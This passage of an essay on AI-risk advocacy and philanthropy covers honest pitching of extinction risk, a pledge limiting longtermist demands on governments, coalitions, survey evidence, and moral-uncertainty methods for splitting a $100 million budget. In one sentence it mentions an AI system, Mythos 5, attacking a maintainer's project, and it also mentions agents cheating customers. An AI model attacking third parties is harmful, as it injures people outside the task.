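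Neel Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022) reduces the case to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda, who works on AI safety, cares more about people alive now than about distant generations and doesn't really identify as a longtermist. His two claims cover only the size of the danger, and someone choosing a career also needs to know how much their work would reduce it.

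Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, gives similar advice, because most people barely care about what might happen even twenty years from now. He suspects that many people who say AI wouldn't kill anyone really doubt that human-level AI will arrive in their lifetimes. If so, an advocate should discuss timing first and ethics much later, if at all.

### Is it honest to leave out the far future?

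Lifland, whose rough cost-per-life estimates appeared earlier, had concluded in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that the benefits to people alive today might not be enough to make existential risk the top priority. He told Alexander that suggesting otherwise "feels intellectually dishonest to some extent". Suppose an advocate ranks AI safety above malaria nets only because of the far future, but tells a student only about the danger to people alive today. The student might give up a career in global health for a reason the advocate considers insufficient.

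The objection doesn't apply to Nanda, who was giving his own reasons. Alexander agreed that philosophers motivated by the far future should say so. His own view rested on an intuition that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland thought the near-term argument would be less misleading if advocates mentioned that intuition too.

Lifland cared most about honesty towards people who might work on the risk directly. He was less sure how much it mattered with donors, and even less sure with policymakers. That ordering is hard to defend, since policymakers spend other people's money and can force companies to obey them. However, an advocate can honestly give an official a reason that is true and sufficient for the policy under discussion, even if the advocate also has another. Giving that reason becomes misleading if the advocate implies that it supports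 a much larger programme, or hides a plan to ask for one later.

In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill worried more about what new supporters would do after joining. He advised promoting goals rather than the means to them. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s, for example, left their movement hostile to one of the best sources of clean energy. People who join only to protect people alive today might want to speed up AI if they came to think the danger was small and the reward was a much longer life. If AI progress slowed, they might lose interest. MacAskill called any agreement between the two groups "a very fragile state of affairs".

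He also doubted that the near-term argument was more popular. In message tests by Rethink Priorities, longtermism and existential risk got similarly good reactions from the educated public, and messages about children and grandchildren were among the most successful. Advocates may therefore do well to talk about the next few generations, whom most people already care about.

### A promise about public money

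Shulman and Thornley would limit what longtermists ask of governments, whatever arguments they use. They want longtermists to commit, as far as possible, to supporting only spending to prevent catastrophes that passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens would pay for out of moral conviction. Under this proposal, longtermists could still try to persuade citizens to care more about the far future, but should not lobby for spending beyond the limit, even in private or after governments have funded everything that passes.

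One reason is respect for other citizens' preferences. Another is that people may fear what longtermists would do with power that nobody could fully hold to account, such as imposing heavy burdens on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. That fear could lead people to push longtermists out of politics, which would be worse for both the present and the future. Shulman and Thornley compare this to a problem devised by Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a stranded man only if he believes the man will pay him once they reach town. The man is better off if he can be trusted to pay even after he is safe.

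The comparison also shows why the promise is hard to make. A strong longtermist who gained power would have an enormous reason to break it, and nobody can promise on behalf of a whole movement. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists support the limit publicly now and help write it into executive orders, regulations and laws, so that other people can enforce it.

Ord welcomed the use of cost-benefit analysis but objected to several parts of the argument. He thought such analysis might persuade civil servants who have to apply it, but that it bores or repels many voters and politicians, and that concern for future generations can move them more. He also rejected any suggestion that appealing to this concern is undemocratic, since people admire leaders who recognized a moral truth, such as the wrongness of slavery, before the public did.

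Thornley replied that the proposal limits what governments fund, and that advocates may use longtermist arguments to help governments reach that limit. Ord was more sympathetic to this version, but they still disagreed about whether exceeding the limit would be wrong or merely hard to achieve. Ord pointed out that governments often adopt small, inefficient safety measures, and nobody calls these undemocratic. Thornley agreed that his objection applies only to policies that would cost citizens far more than they are willing to pay.

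Ord's most practical objection was that the test doesn't work for smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and by Ord's estimate its government values each life at about a fifth as much. The benefits of the $400 billion package would therefore be about 25 times smaller. Even on Shulman and Thornley's best guess, they would fall from $8 trillion to $320 billion, so Britain could not justify paying for the package alone. Thornley answered that countries could share the cost, but Ord noted that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. A promise to stay within the ordinary test would therefore restrict British longtermists much more than American ones.

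### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Allies do not need to share a moral theory. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle a practical question and set aside their disagreement about why the answer is right. Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when people need to act quickly and are unlikely to resolve the deeper disagreement soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

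They suggest four areas of AI policy where this could work: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities secretly shape what people think. In the last area, people who object to the manipulation of citizens today can vote for the same transparency rule as people who fear that a government could use such technology to keep its values in power forever.

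Stix and Maas also describe three weaknesses of such an agreement. It is brittle, because nobody has worked out when it would stop applying. It may end a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy. And it may be only a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which each side interprets differently. They therefore recommend tying any agreement to a specific policy. California's requirement to report some incidents within 15 days is specific enough, unlike a joint call for "safe AI".

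### Which groups might join?

The table lists groups whose aims partly overlap with those of people worried about extinction. It is a rough guide, since members of each group disagree with one another.

| Group | Measures it could support | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Child-safety groups | Testing before release, liability | Giving up chatbot rules to win a law on catastrophes |
| Labour unions | Whistleblower protection, slower automation | Research that makes AI reliable enough to replace workers |
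| Civil-liberties groups | Disclosure, limits on government use of AI | Monitoring users to find dangerous projects |
| Religious groups | Human control over important decisions | Legal rights for digital minds |
| National-security groups | Protection of model weights, tests for weapons abilities | Treaties that slow military AI |

Disclosure and independent testing should attract the most support because every group wants to know what AI systems can do. Alignment research is a less obvious basis for an alliance with unions because employers can replace more workers with agents that reliably follow orders. Success could therefore speed up the job losses that unions oppose.

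The groups also conflict with each other, so a coalition that adds one can lose another. A child-safety campaign might demand that chatbots check every user's age, which could require adults to identify themselves and would alarm civil-liberties groups. National-security officials may want access to the most powerful AI systems so they can use them for surveillance.

A US Senate vote in July 2025 showed how broad an agreement can be. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped lead the effort, argued that the provision would let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. People worried about extinction also wanted states to remain free to act, but senators didn't need to share that worry to vote for removing the provision.

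In October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The statement mentions fears about lost jobs, lost freedom, national security and extinction, so people could sign it for different reasons.

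The statement leaves open who would enforce the ban and how anyone would decide that scientists agreed. If researchers solved alignment, someone who had signed because they feared extinction might want to proceed, while someone who had signed because they worried about jobs would have as much reason to object as before. The two would no longer be allies, though the second could still use the statement's condition of public support to oppose development.

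### Critics who reject the alliance

Some researchers who study AI's present harms do not want to work with people who warn of extinction. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called such people "not natural allies" and accused them of distracting the public. Other critics link longtermism to eugenics. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the two camps compare risks by likelihood and impact, as companies do, but doubt that the harshest critics would agree. They think a truce over a few shared policies, such as audits of algorithms, is possible but perhaps unlikely.

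In 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates how companies and governments use automated systems, published a more detailed criticism, Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they consider near-term and longtermist perspectives "structurally at odds" for as long as longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous future populations, because no violation of a living person's rights can outweigh the result. They also argue that longtermists receive outsized funding and political access, and that warnings about superintelligence suit AI companies because they don't threaten profits. AlgorithmWatch prefers to assess effects on fundamental rights, investigate specific harms and give affected communities a say in decisions.

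The criticism is strong against anyone who would let 10^16 future lives outweigh every present concern. It is weaker against Nanda, whose argument doesn't count those lives. The claim about profits also fails for people who want to ban superintelligence, since leading AI companies are spending heavily to build it. Still, Shulman and Thornley's promise would not satisfy AlgorithmWatch. Müller and Spielkamp object to cost-benefit analysis itself, because it allows gains to some people to outweigh violations of other people's rights. An alliance with them would need firm protections for rights as well as a limit on longtermist spending.

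### What the public thinks

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated several dangers and benefits of AI.

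In the first study, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third and largest study, the effect on catastrophe ratings was 0.25 points, while the effect on immediate-harm ratings fell to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the second study, however, the same headlines lowered ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of significance after correction, and the third study did not find it.

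Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They do not show whether concern about extinction takes attention from other problems in politics, because a person can rate two dangers highly at once, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money.

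Most people also seem to think about extinction in the way Alexander recommends. In the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*) asked British participants which step is worse, from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of humanity, or from there to one that kills everyone. Few chose the second step, the answer that treats extinction as uniquely bad, until the researchers mentioned extinction's long-term consequences. In an American sample, 19% chose it without that prompt and 39% with it.

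In another version, the victims were zebras, and 44% of the British participants considered the second step worse, compared with 23% when the victims were human. Schubert and colleagues infer that people who imagine human victims focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and so think less about the lost future. An advocate who talks about those deaths therefore starts from what already worries most people.

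Still, the public may not put extinction first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. In China, the median answers were 15% and 40%.

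Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority, before asking the same question about humanity. This lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how participants ranked extinction against other issues. Training participants for 10 to 15 minutes in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change the ranking either. Teaching more people the arithmetic behind astronomical-stakes reasoning would probably not create a mass movement. Safety advocates are more likely to win broad support for measures that also help with problems people rank higher.

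### Where would a coalition split?

A federal law that overrode state laws could easily divide a coalition. Suppose Congress proposed a law that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, but would also cancel state chatbot rules that would have prevented 1,000 American deaths.

| Who counts | Lives saved in expectation | Lives lost | Accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans alive now | 330 | 1,000 | No |
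| Everyone alive now | 8,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| 10^16 future people | 10 billion | 1,000 | Yes |

Someone who counts 10^16 future lives would accept the deal even if the new law lowered the risk by only one in a trillion, so child-safety groups have good reason to ask what longtermist allies would trade away. Shulman and Thornley's promise would require longtermists to refuse this deal because it fails the American test, which could make the promise valuable to potential partners. But someone who counts everyone alive now would also want to accept the deal, so leaving out the far future does not remove the conflict.

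Rising costs could cause a second split, because ordinary taxpayers will want to stop adding safety programmes long before longtermists do. Civil-liberties groups might leave the coalition earlier, as soon as someone proposes tracking everyone who rents computing power instead of inspecting a few large companies. National-security groups might leave when an agreement with China begins to limit military systems.

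Making AI safer could cause another split, as MacAskill warned, because those who consider only people alive today would want to launch superintelligence sooner than longtermists would.

Separate agreements on each measure would limit the damage from these disputes, which a single alliance for "AI safety" would have to settle all at once. A union that opposes faster automation could still support whistleblower protection, and a security official who rejects a treaty could still help protect model weights.

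## What does the sorting imply for a robust portfolio?

Members of a coalition can support some measures and stay out of others, but someone who controls a single budget has to choose one mix of grants, even if they cannot decide whether the far future should count.

People often advise such funders to be robust, which can describe either a project or a whole portfolio. A project is robust if people with several moral views would support it, as with making AI agents obey their instructions. A portfolio is robust if it does tolerably well whichever view is right. A robust portfolio can therefore include a project that only one view favours, if that view would otherwise get very little.

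### Expected value, splitting and bargaining

A funder can treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. They score each project under each moral view, multiply each score by their credence in that view (how likely they think it is to be right), and add up the results for each project. This requires a common scale for views that disagree about what matters.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, show how the size of the future can then outweigh other considerations. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime wellbeing for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the chance that nobody is born after it. The sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it adds 700 million lives in expectation.

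The net gain on the view that adds up everyone's wellbeing is 99 times as large as the loss on the view that counts only living people. Someone unsure which view is right should therefore make the sacrifice if their credence in the first is more than about 1% of their credence in the second. If 10^16 future lives were at stake, 0.007% would be enough. Greaves and Ord get a threshold of 1 in 100 million for a project to settle 100,000 planets.

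They admit that such results may be a reason to reject the method, since a tiny credence that it is good to set cats on fire should not determine anyone's decisions. But they think the extinction case is more like insuring a house against an unlikely fire, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in views that add up wellbeing. This defence is weaker when a credence of 1 in 100 million would be enough to decide the matter.

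The result also depends on how the two views are put on a common scale. Greaves and Ord assume that helping a living person has the same value on both views, which differ only over whether future people count. Another approach rescales the scores to give each view equal influence, which makes it much harder for one to dominate. Even on the first approach, nobody knows how much is at stake. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024) describes a model in which the value of the future varies by a factor of 110 million, depending on how risk and growth change over time.

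A funder can avoid needing a common scale by splitting the budget according to credence. With 30% credence in strong longtermism, they would spend 30% of the money as a longtermist would. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, find this attractive but show that it can waste money. Suppose a donor gives equal credence to two views, one on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating anyone is wrong. Half the money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on both views, so the donor should buy nets instead.

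Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose bargaining. The funder imagines a delegate for each view, who controls a share of the budget equal to the funder's credence in that view, regardless of how high the stakes are on that view. The delegates can spend their shares separately or make a deal. If several deals would benefit every delegate, the funder picks the one with the largest product of the delegates' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one delegate's scores by a million multiplies every product by a million, so it doesn't change which deal the funder picks.

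*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a related idea, a moral parliament in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so a narrow majority could still lose, which gives delegates a reason to compromise.

One weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on which choices the delegates discuss together. Kaczmarek and colleagues borrow the case of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work on extinction risk. A common-sense delegate cares most about the killing, and a utilitarian delegate cares most about the money. If they discuss both choices at once, they can agree not to kill and to fund work on extinction risk, but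 if they discuss each choice separately, they have nothing to trade. A funder who sets each programme's budget separately could miss similar deals.

### A $100 million budget

Suppose a funder has $100 million to spend on four kinds of work and is undecided between three views. The table gives made-up scores for how much good each $1 million does, on a separate scale for each view.

| Work | People alive now | Rights-based | Whole future |
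|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Misuse safeguards | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Campaign for a long pause | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Space governance | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The campaign scores −10 for people alive now because many of them might die waiting for cures. It scores zero on the rights-based view because the example assumes that the protection it offers offsets the intrusive enforcement it needs. Scoring rights at all is crude, since a defender of rights may hold that some acts are simply forbidden. The example also assumes that returns do not diminish.

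To calculate expected value, we count one point on the whole-future scale as 1,000 points on either of the others. This ratio is cautious, because 10^16 future lives outnumber the living by more than a million to one. With 1% credence in the whole-future view and 49.5% in each of the others, $1 million for the campaign is worth 0.01 × 10 × 1,000 − 0.495 × 10, or about 95 points. The same amount is worth 90 points for space governance, 49 for agent safety and 19 for misuse safeguards. The next table shows where the money goes under each method at 1% and 30% credence in the whole-future view, with the rest of the funder's credence divided equally between the other two views.

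| Method | 1% credence in the whole-future view | 30% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $100m pause campaign | $100m pause campaign |
| Splitting by credence | $49.5m agent safety, $49.5m misuse safeguards, $1m pause campaign | $35m agent safety, $35m misuse safeguards, $30m pause campaign |
| Bargaining | $57m agent safety, $43m misuse safeguards | $76m agent safety, $24m space governance |

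Under expected value, raising the credence in the whole-future view from 1% to 30% doesn't change the allocation, because that view already determines it at 1%. Diminishing returns would spread the money out, but the credence would still make little difference. If the value of an extra dollar were inversely proportional to what the funder had already spent on that work, the campaign and space governance would together get 73% of the budget at 1% credence and 79% at 30%. The common scale matters far more than the credence. If a point were worth the same on every view, all the money would go to agent safety at either credence.

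Splitting the budget responds to the change in credence, but at 30% it funds projects that work against each other. For people alive now, the $30 million campaign does 300 points of harm, which cancels most of the 350 points of good from the $35 million spent on misuse safeguards.

The delegates can do better by trading. The longtermist replaces the campaign with space governance, which is nearly as good on the whole-future view and harms nobody alive now. In return, the delegate for people alive now moves money from misuse safeguards to agent safety, which the longtermist values four times as highly as misuse safeguards. The table shows each portfolio's score at 30% credence, as a percentage of the highest possible score on each view.

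| Portfolio | People alive now | Rights-based | Whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −100% | 0% | 100% |
| Splitting by credence | 33% | 63% | 48% |
| Bargaining | 61% | 76% | 52% |
| All agent safety | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| $69m agent safety, $31m space governance | 55% | 69% | 56% |

Agent safety is the most robust project, since it does fairly well on all three views. But the last portfolio has the best worst-case result, even though it spends almost a third of the money on a project that is worthless on two of the views. A funder who wants a robust portfolio therefore shouldn't reject all work whose value depends on the far future, even if they doubt the case for it.

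### Who would pay for the work anyway?

There is a good argument for giving stand-alone work less money than these scores suggest. Customers will pay for agents that follow instructions, and governments have reasons to pay for protection against cyberattacks and outbreaks. If they would fund a project anyway, a donor who pays for it mostly saves them money. Hardly anyone except longtermists has a reason to fund rules for distant stars, so their next dollar may do more good there.

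Suppose companies would have paid for four-fifths of the agent safety work in the example anyway. Each $1 million the funder spends on that work then achieves only a fifth as much, and on the whole-future view, space governance goes from about twice as good as agent safety to 11 times as good. No deal would now benefit all three delegates, because the compromise depended on agent safety being useful to everyone. Two delegates now prefer misuse safeguards, which get $70 million, and the longtermist spends $30 million on the pause campaign.

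Four-fifths is probably too high for some of this work. Companies have strong reasons to stop agents from cheating their customers, but weaker reasons to protect strangers, such as the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked. Governments could justify spending much more on AI safety than they have, but a programme that passes a cost-benefit test can still go unfunded. Government money may also arrive too late. A donor can pay now for work that a government would otherwise start in three years, and that delay may matter a great deal.

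The argument that stand-alone work simply lacks money is getting weaker. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which matches the yearly average that Shulman and Thornley proposed for the US government.

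Coefficient Giving now says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* adds that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. Someone who can find and run good projects may therefore add much more than another donor. Small donors may still find worthwhile projects that busy grantmakers have missed.

Neglect alone does not make far-future work valuable either. Few people fund it partly because few know how to influence the distant future. Funders can best apply the argument to individual grants, by asking who else would pay for the work and when. A longtermist might then decline to fund a tool that software companies will soon build for themselves, but pay for independent investigations of AI incidents, which companies have less reason to fund.

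### Errors that every view shares

Spreading money across moral views protects a funder against being wrong about ethics, but much less against being wrong about AI. All three delegates in the example rely on the same guesses about when dangerous systems will arrive and whether safety research works. If advanced systems make today's methods useless, agent safety fails on every view.

The bargain is especially exposed to this because it puts $76 million into one kind of work, agent safety. If agent safety achieved nothing, the bargain would score 0% for people alive now, 0% on the rights-based view and 22% on the whole-future view. Splitting by credence was the worse compromise before, but in this case it would score 5%, 28% and 34%, respectively.

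The funder could insure against this by moving half of the agent safety money to misuse safeguards. With $38 million each for agent safety and misuse safeguards, and $24 million for space governance, the portfolio would score 68%, 68% and 41% if everything worked, and 38%, 30% and 25% if agent safety failed. The longtermist delegate would lose from this change if everything worked, so moral bargaining alone would not produce it.

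A project can also backfire on every view, as safety research would if it sped up dangerous AI. Funding several kinds of work that could fail for different reasons gives some protection against this.

Forecasts about AI also affect spending outside AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the organisation raised its commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason is that it expects much more funding for global health in the coming years, although this depends on the value of very volatile assets. A secondary reason is that advanced AI could make the world so rich that later aid is less necessary. If that forecast is wrong, Coefficient Giving may have both spent too quickly on health and misjudged its work on AI.

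A dominant funder can spread one mistake through a whole field. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* raises this worry, and Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) cites the risk of groupthink as a reason to want more independent funders. Coefficient Giving also diversifies across AI timelines, with one of its AI teams planning for transformative AI within the next few years and the others preparing for a range of dates.

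### How two organisations divide their money

When it was still called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving decided to put significant resources behind each "worldview" it found highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the best one. A worldview combines moral beliefs with beliefs about evidence and how change happens. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which focus on global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals.

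Coefficient Giving allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall. This is closer to splitting by credence than to maximising expected value, but it follows no precise formula. Coefficient Giving mainly argues that there may be no common scale for comparing the worldviews. It also says that the best opportunities in each area run out, and that working in several areas makes it easier to change course. It accepts that this approach will not do the most good by any single standard, and suggests that smaller donors may sensibly concentrate on one area.

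The worldview about catastrophic risk covers both disasters that would cause extraordinary harm and those that would permanently limit humanity's potential, so these categories do not separate work that is justified on its own from work whose case depends on the far future. A funder could diversify the overall portfolio carefully and still spend the entire catastrophic-risk budget as a strong longtermist would. Splitting that budget further, between work that protects people alive today and work that mainly benefits distant generations, would make the choice explicit.

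Rethink Priorities makes more of its assumptions explicit. Its *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users choose how many delegates each worldview gets and how the delegates divide money among charitable projects. In May 2026 the organisation launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which uses the model of diminishing returns described earlier. It says the model also covers moral weights, discounting, attitudes to risk, uncertainty about AI and ways of combining ethical views. By its count, only 2% of the resources that effective altruists spend on setting priorities go to comparisons between causes.

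The fund comes with a short quiz, the Donor Compass, that shows donors how their values would change the recommended mix. The calculated allocation is useful only if the quiz asks about the values that matter most. One reader of Rethink Priorities' announcement did not recall any questions in the simple version about discounting the long-term future or the value of creating additional people. A donor's answers to those questions largely determine whether they should fund space governance.
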